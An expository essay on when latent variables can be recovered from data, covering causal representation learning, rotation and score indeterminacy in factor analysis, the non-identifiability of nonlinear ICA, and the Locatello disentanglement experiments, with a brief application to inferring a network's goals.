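# Identifiability of latent variables in causal representation learning, and what it can show about a network's goals

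## Stating what it means to recover a latent variable

A latent variable is a quantity that researchers do not observe but assume helps generate the data they do observe. Psychologists treat general intelligence this way when they use it to explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Identifiability theory is the study of when data determine such a quantity, and of what remains undetermined however much data researchers collect. Causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning that relies heavily on this theory, aims to recover both latent variables and the cause-and-effect relations among them from raw data such as images.

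The theory is older than machine learning. In *The Identification Zoo* (2018), the economist Arthur Lewbel dates the textbook case to 1915, when Philip Wright noticed that what looked like an upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced the term "identifiability" in 1949. According to *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020), he wanted to separate the errors that come from a finite sample from the limits that remain even with infinitely many observations, and identifiability concerns only the latter.

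### The basic model

*The Causal Chambers* (2024) describes a physical light tunnel with a lamp at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarizing filters between them. The angle between the filters governs how much light gets through. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) used such a tunnel to test recovery methods. The five inputs are the brightness of the red, green and blue LEDs (R, G, B) and the two filter angles (α₁ and α₂), and the outputs are images. An algorithm that receives only the images has to treat the five inputs as latent, while the experimenters know them and can check its answers.

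Write z for the list of latent variables, x for the observation and f for the function that turns one into the other:

x = f(z)

The function f is called the mixing function, and like z, it is unknown. Many versions of the model add noise, x = f(z) + ε. Most of the theory also assumes that f is injective, meaning that two different settings of the latents never produce the same observation. In the tunnel, the filters dim the light by a factor that depends on cos²(α₁ − α₂), so overall brightness depends on the angles only through their difference. The assumption still holds because the separate angles show up in a halo of light reflected off the filter frames.

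Injectivity is much weaker than identifiability. Gamella and colleagues trained an ordinary supervised model on images labelled with the true inputs, and it reliably recovered all five from images it had not seen, so the information is there. Take the labels away and the algorithm has to work out f and z together from x alone. The trouble is then easy to write down, as Moran and Aragam (2026) do in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*. For any invertible function m,

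x = f(z) = f(m⁻¹(m(z))).

For any invertible map m, latents m(z) with the mixing function f∘m⁻¹ produce the same images as latents z with the mixing function f. Every identifiability result excludes some of these alternatives m. A researcher can exclude them by restricting the allowed mixing functions or latent distributions, or by collecting richer data.

### The definition

A simple example has a lamp, a filter and a light sensor. The lamp has brightness z, the filter multiplies it by a constant a, and the sensor reads x = a·z. Suppose the reading is 6, in arbitrary units. Then a = 2 with z = 3 fits, and so does a = 3 with z = 2. More readings do not help, because doubling a and halving every z leaves them all unchanged, so the data determine only the product a·z.

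Assumptions can reduce the ambiguity. If the researcher measures brightness in units of its own standard deviation, the spread of the readings gives the size of a but not its sign. The sign must be positive because a filter cannot pass a negative fraction of the light. Together, these two assumptions leave a single value of a, which is only as reliable as they are.

For the general definition, let θ stand for everything the model leaves unknown, typically the mixing function and the distribution of the latents, and let P(x; θ) be the distribution of observations that θ produces. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give the strict version: a model is identifiable if P(x; θ) = P(x; θ′) for all x implies θ = θ′. Models with latent variables almost never meet that standard. The usual definition, which Khemakhem, Kingma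 and colleagues (2019) set out in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, relaxes the conclusion:

P(x; θ) = P(x; θ′) for all x ⟹ θ ~ θ′

Here ~ is an equivalence relation that the researcher states in advance, such as "equal up to a change of units". It groups solutions into equivalence classes. Solutions in the same class fit the data equally well, and the assumptions do not distinguish between them. In the sensor example without the extra assumptions, two pairs of a filter constant and a brightness scale belong to the same class if their products are equal.

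The definition compares distributions, so it applies to the model, not to the method used to fit it. If a model doesn't meet the definition, a better optimiser or a larger sample won't change that. This matters for variational autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress data into a few latent numbers and regenerate the data from them. They are trained to match the distribution of the observations. Khemakhem and colleagues point out that without an identifiability guarantee, training ensures only this match, and the learned latents are generally meaningless. Realistic regenerated images are therefore poor evidence that a network has found the lamp colours.

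Even when a model is not identifiable, some function of its parameters may be. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the example of a program that simulates a coin toss by drawing a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then printing heads if the number is positive. The coin shows heads about 69% of the time both when μ = 1 and σ = 2 and when μ = 2 and σ = 4. No number of tosses can determine μ or σ individually, but the tosses do determine the ratio μ/σ. It is often more useful to know which quantities are identifiable than whether the whole model is.

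### Linear, block and componentwise recovery

Three equivalence classes come up constantly. Write ẑ for the latents that an algorithm learns.

Linear recovery means that ẑ = Az for some unknown invertible matrix A, often with a constant added. This preserves all the information, but a learned coordinate may be a mixture such as 0.5R + 0.3G − α₁, which corresponds to no single control on the apparatus. The rotation problem in factor analysis is a special case. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove such a guarantee for a large family of discriminative models, though it relates two fitted models to each other, not a model to the world.

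Block recovery means that the algorithm recovers a group of latents as a whole but may mix its members together. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) defines it as learning a block that is related to the true block by an invertible function, so that the two contain the same information. For example, three learned numbers might jointly determine R, G and B and contain no information about the filter angles, even if no single number represents R.

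Componentwise recovery means that each learned coordinate is an invertible function of exactly one true latent, though the order of the coordinates is unknown. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Who Guards the Guardians?* with an electrical circuit whose latents are temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. The learned list (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V) meets the definition because each entry gives one quantity on a distorted scale. The definition excludes a list in which every entry is a weighted sum of all four quantities.

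Componentwise recovery and linear recovery do not imply each other, so a paper that establishes one has not established the other. A learned variable equal to the cube of a resistance fits componentwise recovery but not linear recovery, while a weighted sum of several latent variables fits linear recovery but not componentwise recovery.

### What causal representation learning adds

So far the latents have been a bare list. Suppose now that the experimenters program the tunnel so that the green LED partly follows the red one:

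R := U_R
G := 0.8·R + U_G

where U_R and U_G are independent random numbers. This is a structural causal model, a set of assignments that compute each variable from its direct causes and some noise of its own. Each assignment is a mechanism. An arrow from every cause to its effect gives the causal graph, here R → G, which most of the theory assumes to contain no loops. Gamella and colleagues programmed relations of this general kind among their five inputs. Their optics are real, but the causal structure behind the images is synthetic, and their test accordingly bears on assumptions about the mixing function and not on assumptions about the causal model.

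An intervention changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the others alone. If the program starts sampling G (green) independently of R (red), the intervention is perfect, because it cuts the variable off from its causes. If the program only adds 5 to the old formula, the intervention is imperfect, because G still depends on R. An environment is a data set collected under one fixed set of mechanisms. For one experiment, Gamella and colleagues took 10,000 images in each of six environments.

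*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) describes the field's central problem as discovering causal variables, and notes that most earlier work on causality took those variables as given. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) makes the same distinction. In causal discovery, the variables are observed and only the graph is unknown, whereas in causal representation learning both are unknown. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) accordingly defines the target as both the latent variables and their graph.

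Recovering the latents does not by itself recover the causal graph. The joint distribution of R and G factors both as P(R)·P(G | R) and as P(G)·P(R | G), so even if someone could read R and G directly, a single passive data set may not be enough to tell which colour drives the other. An unknown mixing function adds a second ambiguity. Substituting the two assignments into f makes the image a function of U_R and U_G, which are independent and have no arrow between them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that this model without an arrow fits a single data set just as well as the true one.

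Interventions can distinguish R and G from U_R and U_G, but the kind of intervention can matter as much as the number. The perfect intervention on green stops G from depending on R, so the second arrowless coordinate, G − 0.8·R, now depends on R. The two coordinates are no longer independent, which rules out the arrowless account. The imperfect intervention only raises the second coordinate by 5, so the coordinates stay independent and the wrong account still fits.

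### The four parts of a claim

A claim that latents are identifiable should specify the target, the data, the assumptions and the equivalence class. General treatments of identifiability in statistics and economics have much the same structure. Basse and Bojinov separate what one wants to learn, what one knows and the universe of possibilities that connects them, and call the set of answers compatible with the data and assumptions the identification region. The table gives the four parts for the light sensor and for a theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues about two causal latents.

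| Part | Light sensor, x = a·z | Two causal latents |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The filter constant a | Both latents and the graph between them |
| Data | Unlimited readings of x | The distribution of x in three environments: one undisturbed, and one for a perfect intervention on each latent |
| Assumptions | a is constant | Exactly two latents; one smooth, invertible mixing function in all environments; no dependence that happens to cancel out; mechanisms not fine-tuned to one another |
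| Equivalence class | a up to any non-zero factor | Each latent up to an invertible rescaling; relabelling allowed if the graph is relabelled to match |

It is easy to leave unclear which variables a representation is supposed to recover. In the circuit that Joshi and colleagues use, temperature fixes resistance, and resistance and current together fix voltage. The four quantities have only two degrees of freedom, so a representation that holds only temperature and current loses no information. Which variables count as "the" latents depends on what the representation is for, and Joshi and colleagues stress that nobody can determine this from the representation itself.

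"Data" here means what unlimited data of a given kind would reveal. The kind has to be explicit, because images labelled by which of six environments they came from support conclusions that the same images, pooled without labels, may not. Lewbel argues that identification requires a model even in a purely experimental setting, because we still have to assume how the data arose and how the instruments recorded them. How informative the result is depends on the equivalence class. Any model is identifiable up to "whatever fits the data equally well", and *ICE-BeeM* (2020) requires that the class be narrow enough to support meaningful conclusions.

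The same four demands apply to claims about a trained network's goals. A goal variable is an internal variable that sets which outcomes a network's behaviour is directed at. Suppose a network chooses actions by multiplying the estimated probability of an outcome by a weight on that outcome. A probability of 0.2 with a weight of 10 and a probability of 0.4 with a weight of 5 lead to the same choice. If behaviour depends only on such products, researchers cannot determine the weights from records of behaviour unless some further assumption fixes the probabilities, for the same reason that they cannot determine the filter constant from the sensor. Researchers can also read a network's internal activations, which provide much more information than behaviour. Joshi and colleagues report that interpretability researchers now recognise identifiability as a prerequisite for interpreting learned features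 reliably. But anyone who identifies a pattern of activations as the network's goal still has to define the goal variable, state what links it to the activations and the behaviour, and say which other candidates would fit equally well.

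## Checking linear factor models for rotation and score indeterminacy

Charles Spearman introduced factor analysis in the early twentieth century, with general intelligence, or g, as the single latent variable behind pupils' test scores. Later versions of the model allow several latent variables, or common factors:

x = Λz + e

Here x holds a person's scores on p test items, z holds m common factors, and e holds whatever is peculiar to each item, including measurement error. The matrix Λ contains the loadings, which give the effect of each factor on each item. Suppose that the items and factors all have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the factors are uncorrelated with one another and with e. Suppose too that the entries of e are uncorrelated with one another. The covariance matrix of the items is then

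Σ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix of the unique variances, meaning the variances of the entries of e. If everything has a normal distribution, Σ contains all that the data can reveal about the model. Any change to the model that leaves Σ alone therefore fits equally well.

### Rotation

Take four tests and two factors. The table gives one set of loadings, and the same set after a turn of 45 degrees.

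| Test | Original loadings | Loadings after the turn | Unique variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8, 0 | 0.57, −0.57 | 0.36 |
| Reading | 0.6, 0 | 0.42, −0.42 | 0.64 |
| Arithmetic | 0, 0.7 | 0.49, 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Geometry | 0, 0.5 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.75 |

The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on each factor, summed over the factors. Vocabulary and reading correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 under the original loadings. After the rotation, the sum is 0.57 × 0.42 + 0.57 × 0.42, which is again 0.48 apart from rounding. Vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at zero before the rotation, and still do afterward because their two products cancel.

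The original loadings, however, suggest separate verbal and mathematical abilities, while the rotated loadings suggest a general ability that raises all four scores and a second factor that raises mathematics scores but lowers language scores. We can't tell which interpretation is right from these correlations, however much data we collect.

The same holds for any orthogonal matrix R, that is, any matrix with RRᵀ = I. Replace Λ with ΛR and z with Rᵀz. The product ΛR·Rᵀz equals Λz, the new factors are still uncorrelated with variance 1, and

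(ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛRRᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ.

If the researcher also allows correlated factors, R only has to be invertible (with the factors rescaled to variance 1), so in general the factors are recovered only up to an invertible linear transformation.

The data in this small example also can't determine the unique variances, Ψ. Steiger, in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's* (1994), notes that four items can never do so for a two-factor model. The correlation of 0.48, for example, fits loadings of 0.8 and 0.6, but it also fits 0.96 and 0.5. Adding items usually solves this problem, though it doesn't remove the rotation indeterminacy. Steiger's guideline is that the data almost certainly determine Ψ when (p − m)² is greater than p + m, as with six items (p) and two factors (m).

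### When a rotation rule finds something real

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone wanted researchers to choose the rotation with "simple structure", in which each factor affects only some of the items. Browne (2001) lists Thurstone's five rules in *An Overview of Analytic Rotation in Exploratory Factor Analysis*. The most basic is that every row of the loading matrix should contain at least one zero. The original loadings in the table meet this rule, but the rotated loadings contain no zeros.

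Henry Kaiser's varimax criterion (1958) turns the idea into a calculation. It squares the loadings, takes the variance of the squares within each column, and adds up the columns:

V = Σₖ [ (1/p) Σⱼ λⱼₖ⁴ − ( (1/p) Σⱼ λⱼₖ² )² ]

The criterion V is large when each column mixes large loadings with near-zero ones. It is 0.114 for the original loadings and 0.011 after the rotation, and no rotation gives a higher value than the original. Both sets of loadings fit the data equally well, so V can be used to choose between them but isn't evidence that the choice is correct.

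Whether a factor analysis finds something like general intelligence can depend on the rotation criterion. Browne reports that varimax became popular partly because it was less prone than an earlier criterion, quartimax, to produce a general factor. But varimax can miss a simple structure that exists. Thurstone built a test case from thirty hypothetical boxes, computing 26 variables from three basic measurements of each box. Only three of the 26 depend on a single measurement. A researcher who knows how the variables arose can rotate by hand to a simple structure, but varimax fails to find it. Browne attributes the failure to the number of variables that depend on several factors at once.

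The choice of rotation can rest on more than convention if the factors are not normally distributed. When two independent normal factors with equal variance are plotted against each other, the cloud of points is circular, so it looks the same from every angle. By Maxwell's theorem, no other distribution of independent variables has this property. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, use the theorem to explain why varimax often yields interpretable factors, even though Anderson and Rubin had shown in 1956 that all rotations fit a normal model equally well.

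Suppose each of two independent factors is zero for 90% of people and is equally likely to be c or −c for the rest. Each factor has a kurtosis (the average fourth power after standardizing) of 10, compared with 3 for a normal variable. An equally weighted sum of the two factors has a kurtosis of 6.5. For standardized, uncorrelated scores, maximizing the varimax criterion amounts to maximizing fourth powers, so varimax recovers the original factors. If the factors are normal, every rotation gives a kurtosis of 3, so the criterion doesn't favor any of them.

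Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax recovers the factors, up to sign and order, when they are independent and have kurtosis above 3. Any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time satisfies the kurtosis condition. So when Thurstone looked for zeros, he was informally testing the assumption that makes rotation meaningful. Independent component analysis, a family of methods for separating mixed signals, also relies on Maxwell's theorem.

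The guarantee does not cover all ordinary uses of varimax. It applies directly to rotating people's scores, whereas Kaiser's criterion is applied to loadings. Rohe and Zeng extend it to loadings that behave like independent draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, but four tests are too few to check this. The factors also have to be independent, and verbal and mathematical ability may well not be. The proof assumes unlimited data. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) explains that success in a finite sample depends on the number of cases, the number of factors and the heaviness of the tails.

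### Why known loadings leave the scores open

Even if a researcher knows Λ and Ψ exactly and has a good reason for the choice of rotation, the items do not determine each person's factor values. The light tunnel's mixing function was injective, so each image corresponded to one setting of the inputs. In a factor model, however, m common factors and p unique parts produce only p scores, so many combinations of them give the same x. Steiger stresses that this indeterminacy is not a sampling problem, since it remains when the whole population has taken the test.

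With a single factor, the argument takes a few lines. Let ẑ be the best linear prediction of z from the items, and let ρ² be the share of the factor's variance that the items predict. If item j has loading λⱼ and unique variance ψⱼ, then

ρ² = S / (1 + S), where S = Σⱼ λⱼ²/ψⱼ.

The variance of ẑ is ρ², which is less than 1, so ẑ is not itself a valid factor. To make up the missing variance, take any variable s that has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with all the items. A column of computer-generated random numbers will do. Then define

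z′ = ẑ + √(1 − ρ²)·s
z″ = ẑ − √(1 − ρ²)·s

Both have variance ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1. Both also have the right covariance with every item, because s adds nothing to it. The residuals x − λz′ are then uncorrelated with z′ and have covariance matrix Ψ, as the model requires, and the same goes for z″. (If the model also demands normal distributions, s has to be normal.) The correlation between the two solutions is

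ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1.

No pair of solutions can have a lower correlation, because every solution contains ẑ and the remaining parts of z′ and z″ are already exact opposites. Louis Guttman published this minimum correlation in 1955 as an index of how indeterminate a factor is. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, derives it for models with several correlated factors.

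An item with a loading of 0.5 has a unique variance of 0.75, so it adds 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 to S.

| Items with loading 0.5 | ρ² | Lowest correlation between two solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 27 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 57 | 0.95 | 0.9 |

In the three-item case, two uncorrelated variables can each satisfy the model's requirements for the factor, even though the predicted score ẑ correlates with the factor at √0.5 ≈ 0.71, which many researchers would find respectable.

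The two solutions can also rank people differently. In the three-item case, someone who scores one standard deviation above average on every item has ẑ = 1, and someone with average scores has ẑ = 0. Let s be −1 for the high scorer and +1 for the average one. Under z′ their factor values are 0.29 and 0.71, so the average scorer ranks higher. Under z″ the values are 1.71 and −0.71, so the high scorer does. Both rankings are compatible with the same loadings, correlations and item scores.

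Computing 2ρ² − 1 from a fitted model is easy, and the statistical package psych includes a function that does it. But the Personality Project notes in the package's documentation that researchers rarely report the lack of determinacy.

### The dispute over measuring a trait

The mathematician Edwin Bidwell Wilson pointed out in a 1928 review of Spearman's book *The Abilities of Man* that many different variables could serve as g. He had already tried to explain the problem to Spearman over dinner at Harvard, but neither Spearman nor the other guests could follow the argument. The exchange went on for years and then lapsed. Guttman took the subject up in the 1950s, and Peter Schönemann revived it in the 1970s.

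Researchers agree on the algebra but disagree about whether a fitted factor model justifies saying that a test measures a trait. They usually name a factor by looking at which items load on it. But when ρ² = 0.5, two uncorrelated variables can have identical loadings, so both would get the same name. Peeters concludes that the parameters do not determine what a factor means.

David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that score indeterminacy is ordinary uncertainty. The factor is a random quantity, and the item scores narrow it down to a distribution instead of a point. For the high scorer above, that distribution has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.71, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 2.4. *Factor Indeterminacy as Metrological Uncertainty* (2019) similarly compares the indeterminacy to uncertainty in physics, where a statement of uncertainty is a crucial part of any measurement. Unlike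 Bartholomew, it treats the uncertainty as a threat to the validity of psychological measurement.

Michael Maraun objected in 1996 that Bartholomew's account assumes a single factor whose value is merely unknown. Maraun argued that the only criterion for being a common factor is satisfying the model's equations, which infinitely many variables do. He held that talk of one underlying trait comes from metaphors that are not part of the mathematics.

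Maraun seems right about what the equations establish, but they do not rule out that one particular variable produced the scores. If three noisy sensors recorded a lamp's brightness, the same indeterminacy would arise, yet nobody would conclude that the lamp had infinitely many brightnesses, because a better instrument could measure the brightness directly. Bartholomew's interval is appropriate in that setting. Psychologists seldom have a better instrument for intelligence, so the case for a single trait has to rest on other evidence.

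Roderick McDonald replied to Maraun that if indeterminacy discredits factor analysis, it also discredits nearly all of psychological measurement, including item response theory, the family of models behind many modern tests. This argument concerns the consequences of accepting Maraun's conclusion and does not change the algebra. McDonald proposed defining a trait by a whole domain of possible items, from which any test takes a sample. Stanley Mulaik defended a related idea, in which researchers keep adding items and check whether the earlier factors remain.

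Peeters proves that the factors become fully determined as the number of items grows without limit, provided that every added item fits the same model, each factor affects a steady share of the items, and the loadings do not shrink toward zero. Steiger, who had worked with Schönemann and taken part in the dispute over indeterminacy, calls it circular to assume that items nobody has written yet will share the factors of the current test. He expects that in practice new items will change the factors. He also thinks Mulaik's sequence of studies does not help, because at any moment the evidence determines the factors only as far as the latest set of items does.

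Steiger's objection is strongest for short questionnaires, where someone has to write each item and eventually runs out of good ones. It is weaker when thousands of measurements plausibly share a few causes, as the pixels of an image do. Peeters similarly suggests that the model may be unsuited to traditional behavioural surveys but well suited to data with very many features.

In 1976, Schönemann and Steiger proposed a different solution, replacing factors with components. A component is a fixed weighted sum of the observed items, so each person's value can be calculated directly from their responses. However, the residuals can no longer all be uncorrelated, and a component summarizes the items but is not assumed to be their hidden cause.

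At the opposite extreme from Peeters's limit, the items carry no information about the factor. Then ρ² = 0 and the minimum correlation between two valid solutions is −1, so one can be the exact reverse of the other. Peeters links this case to "posterior collapse" in variational autoencoders, where the inferred distribution of a latent is the same whatever the input. Peeters argues that the model itself can cause this collapse, which engineers often blame on the training method, and that adding layers of latents makes it worse because each layer has fewer variables below it to determine it. The proof covers the linear model, and the extension to deep networks is a thought experiment.

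### What identified parameters can support

A model can be identifiable by the definition, with θ fully determined, even if the latent value for each case is not. In a factor model, θ consists of the loadings and variances, which describe a population. Knowing θ is enough to say how strongly a test depends on a factor, but saying that one applicant has more of the trait than another requires z, so ρ² or 2ρ² − 1 should also be reported.

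The model alone doesn't determine how a factor correlates with an outside variable, but an added assumption can. Suppose shoe size is uncorrelated with all three items in the earlier example. A researcher can still use standardized shoe size as s, and the resulting z′ correlates with shoe size at 0.71 and z″ at −0.71. To rule this out, the researcher has to assume that shoe size is uncorrelated with the items' unique parts, so that any link to the items runs through the factor. The correlation between shoe size and the factor must then be zero, even though each person's factor value is as uncertain as before.

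## Why independence does not identify nonlinear latents

Independent component analysis (ICA) avoids both indeterminacies of the factor model by making stronger assumptions. Engineers use it, for example, to separate several voices recorded by several microphones. The basic model is

x = Az

where z holds the latent variables, usually called sources, and A is an unknown invertible matrix. There are as many sources as observed variables and there is no noise, so anyone who knows A can compute every source value exactly. That takes care of the scores. To fix the rotation, ICA assumes that the sources are independent, which is stronger than uncorrelated, and that at most one of them has a normal distribution.

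### The linear case

Darmois and Skitovich proved in the early 1950s that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a non-zero weight in both sums is normal. Comon (1994) used this theorem in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* to derive the main result, that the data determine the sources up to their order and scale. The scale is undetermined for the same reason as in the light-sensor example, and the order is undetermined because the model does not specify which source comes first.

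For two sources with smooth densities, a shorter proof is possible, adapted here from the 2023 review by Hyvärinen and colleagues. Rescale the data so that the observed variables are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The only remaining unknown is then an angle φ. Suppose an algorithm returns ẑ, which is the true z turned by φ, and let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the logarithms of the true sources' densities. The log density of ẑ is

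ℓ₁(ẑ₁ cos φ + ẑ₂ sin φ) + ℓ₂(−ẑ₁ sin φ + ẑ₂ cos φ).

If ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ are independent, this expression must split into a function of ẑ₁ plus a function of ẑ₂. Differentiating once with respect to each variable must therefore give zero:

sin φ cos φ · [ℓ₁″(z₁) − ℓ₂″(z₂)] = 0.

The equation holds if φ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the sources or flips their signs. Otherwise ℓ₁″(z₁) must equal ℓ₂″(z₂) for every pair of values. Since z₁ and z₂ vary independently, both second derivatives must be the same constant, which is possible only if both sources are normal. If only one source is normal, the other's second derivative still varies, so only multiples of 90 degrees satisfy the equation. If both are normal, every angle satisfies it, which is the rotation problem of factor analysis again.

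If only some sources are normal, the non-normal ones can still be recovered, but the normal ones stay mixed with one another (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, *Independent Component Analysis*, 2001).

Uniform sources make the result easy to see. Suppose two lamps have independent brightnesses z₁ and z₂, each uniform between 0 and 1. One sensor sees only the first lamp and the other sees both:

x₁ = z₁
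x₂ = z₁ + z₂

When plotted against each other, the brightnesses fill a square and the readings fill a parallelogram whose edges are parallel to the columns of A. A linear method can turn the parallelogram back into a square with its sides along the axes. It can rule out a tilted square because near a corner of one, one coordinate nearly determines the other, so the two are not independent.

### Building independent variables from any data

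If we replace the matrix with an arbitrary smooth, invertible function, so that x = f(z), there are always infinitely many solutions with independent latents, and they can differ by more than order and scale. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed this in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998; journal paper 1999). One of the constructions behind the result dates back to Darmois in 1952 and works directly on the observations.

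For the two sensors, it goes as follows.

1. Choose a reading to start from, say the total x₂. Replace it with its percentile, ẑ₁ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂). This number is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Among all observations with the same total, find the percentile of the other reading: ẑ₂ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁ | X₂ = x₂).
3. Whatever the total is, ẑ₂ is uniform between 0 and 1. Knowing ẑ₁ therefore gives no information about ẑ₂, so the two are independent.
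4. To get the readings back, convert ẑ₁ into a total, then use ẑ₂ to find x₁ among the observations with that total. No information has been lost.

With more observed variables, each new one gets a percentile among the cases that match on all the earlier ones.

If the lamps are at 0.2 and 0.6, the sensors read 0.2 and 0.8. The probability of a total of at most 0.8 is 0.8²/2 = 0.32. Given a total of 0.8, the first lamp is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.8, so 0.2 is at the 25th percentile. The construction therefore gives (0.32, 0.25). Starting from the first sensor instead happens to give the true brightnesses. The table adds two settings.

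| True lamps | Sensor readings | Latents, starting from sensor 1 | Latents, starting from sensor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.20, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.25 |
| 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.08, 0.50 |
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.32, 0.50 |

From the first row to the second, only the second lamp changes, but both numbers in the last column change. From the first row to the third, both lamps change, but only one number changes. So the last column is not a relabelled or rescaled version of the lamps, yet its two variables are independent, uniform and enough to reproduce every reading.

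The sensors in this example are linear, and linear ICA would have recovered the lamps from the same readings. The second solution is possible only because the researcher no longer assumes that the mixing is linear.

Nothing in the data favours one starting point over another. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, call it absurd that, on the basis of independence alone, any observed variable could count as one of the components. A researcher could also start from some smooth combination of the readings instead of a single raw reading.

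Assuming non-normal latents does not help either. A percentile can be converted into a variable with any continuous distribution, so the false latents can have the same distributions as the true ones. In the linear case, the shape of a source's distribution was informative because a weighted sum of sources generally has a different shape, but an unrestricted nonlinear function can change the shape back.

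### Rotating through the normal distribution

A second construction starts from the true latents and produces alternatives to them. Rotating a uniform square directly would make its coordinates dependent, but independent standard normal variables stay independent when rotated, so the construction first converts the latents to standard normal variables. For independent latents that are uniform between 0 and 1, it has three steps.

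1. Convert each latent to a standard normal variable by matching percentiles.
2. Rotate the pair by any angle.
3. Convert each new coordinate back to a uniform variable, again by matching percentiles.

The first and last steps transform each coordinate separately, so they preserve independence. The rotation preserves it because the variables are normal at that stage. The table shows what a clockwise rotation of 45 degrees does to two points.

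| Original latents | As normal values | After the turn | Back to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84, 0.84 | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 | 0.92, 0.50 |
| 0.84, 0.16 | 1, −1 | 0, −1.41 | 0.50, 0.08 |

The three-step map sends the original points, which differ in only one latent, to points that differ in both. This map is one of the alternatives m from the basic model, with f∘m⁻¹ as its mixing function. Requiring independent latents with a known distribution excludes many such maps, but it allows this one and a different one for every other angle.

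Many deep generative models don't need the conversion. The standard variational autoencoder already assumes independent normal latents, so a rotation is enough to produce different latents that are still independent, as Hyvärinen and colleagues point out in their review.

In the short proof for the linear case, one angle had to satisfy the equation at every point. A smooth nonlinear function is approximately linear near each point, but the approximating matrix can differ from point to point. The textbook by Hyvärinen and colleagues describes a calculation by Lin in which, with n sources, independence leaves n(n − 1)/2 numbers free at each point. With two sources, that is one free number at each point, rather than one angle for the whole data set as in the linear model.

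### The disentanglement experiments

In the late 2010s, many machine learning researchers tried to learn "disentangled" representations from unlabelled images. The term had no agreed definition, but it usually meant that changing one underlying factor, such as an object's position, should change one learned coordinate. The leading methods were variational autoencoders with an extra penalty, generally meant to make the learned latents independent.

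Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, applied the older impossibility argument to this programme. They proved that, for any two or more independent latents with a joint density, infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution of the latents unchanged while making every new latent depend on every old one almost everywhere. The proof converts the latents to normal variables, rotates them, and converts them back.

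Suppose a method recovers the true factors perfectly from a set of images. By the theorem, a different process whose latents thoroughly mix those factors would have produced the same distribution of images. The method receives only images, so it would return the same representation if that process had generated them, and the representation would then be wrong.

Locatello and colleagues also ran a large experiment to see how the methods perform on actual images, which the theorem doesn't cover. They trained six methods at six penalty strengths each, with 50 random seeds per setting, on seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 models. A random seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the initial weights. Every model had the same architecture and ten latent dimensions. The images showed simple shapes, cars and toy objects whose true factors were known, and the researchers scored each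 representation against those factors with six measures.

No method was consistently best. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. Locatello and colleagues attribute the rest to the random seed. In many cases a lucky run with a poor setting scored higher than an unlucky run with a good one.

This would matter less if researchers could recognise the good runs, but the study found no reliable way to do so without the true factors. Scores that can be computed from unlabelled data, such as the reconstruction error, showed no clear relation to disentanglement. The researchers also tried choosing settings on one data set, where labels were available, and reusing them elsewhere. They compared the chosen setting, trained with a new seed, to a randomly selected model:

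| Where the chosen setting was tried | Share of trials in which it matched or beat a random model |
|---|---|
| Same data set, same measure | 80.7% |
| Same data set, different measure | 62.6% |
| Different data set, same measure | 59.3% |
| Different data set, different measure | 54.9% |

Good settings therefore exist, but someone who has labels for only a different data set does little better than chance at finding them. The longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports that whether a representation counts as disentangled can also depend on the measure used.

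The experiment is consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't show that non-identifiability caused the variation between seeds. Training can also get stuck in poor solutions, which would make results vary between seeds even for an identifiable model. The penalties also didn't fully do what they were designed to do. The encoder of a variational autoencoder returns a distribution for each image, and researchers normally use the mean of that distribution as the representation. Stronger penalties generally made samples from these distributions less correlated, but for most methods they made the means more correlated.

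The study also fixed its penalty strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with different strengths. Its strongest practical result is about model selection, and it implies that a paper displaying one well-disentangled model has shown that such a model exists but not that anyone could have found it without labels.

### What the impossibility leaves open

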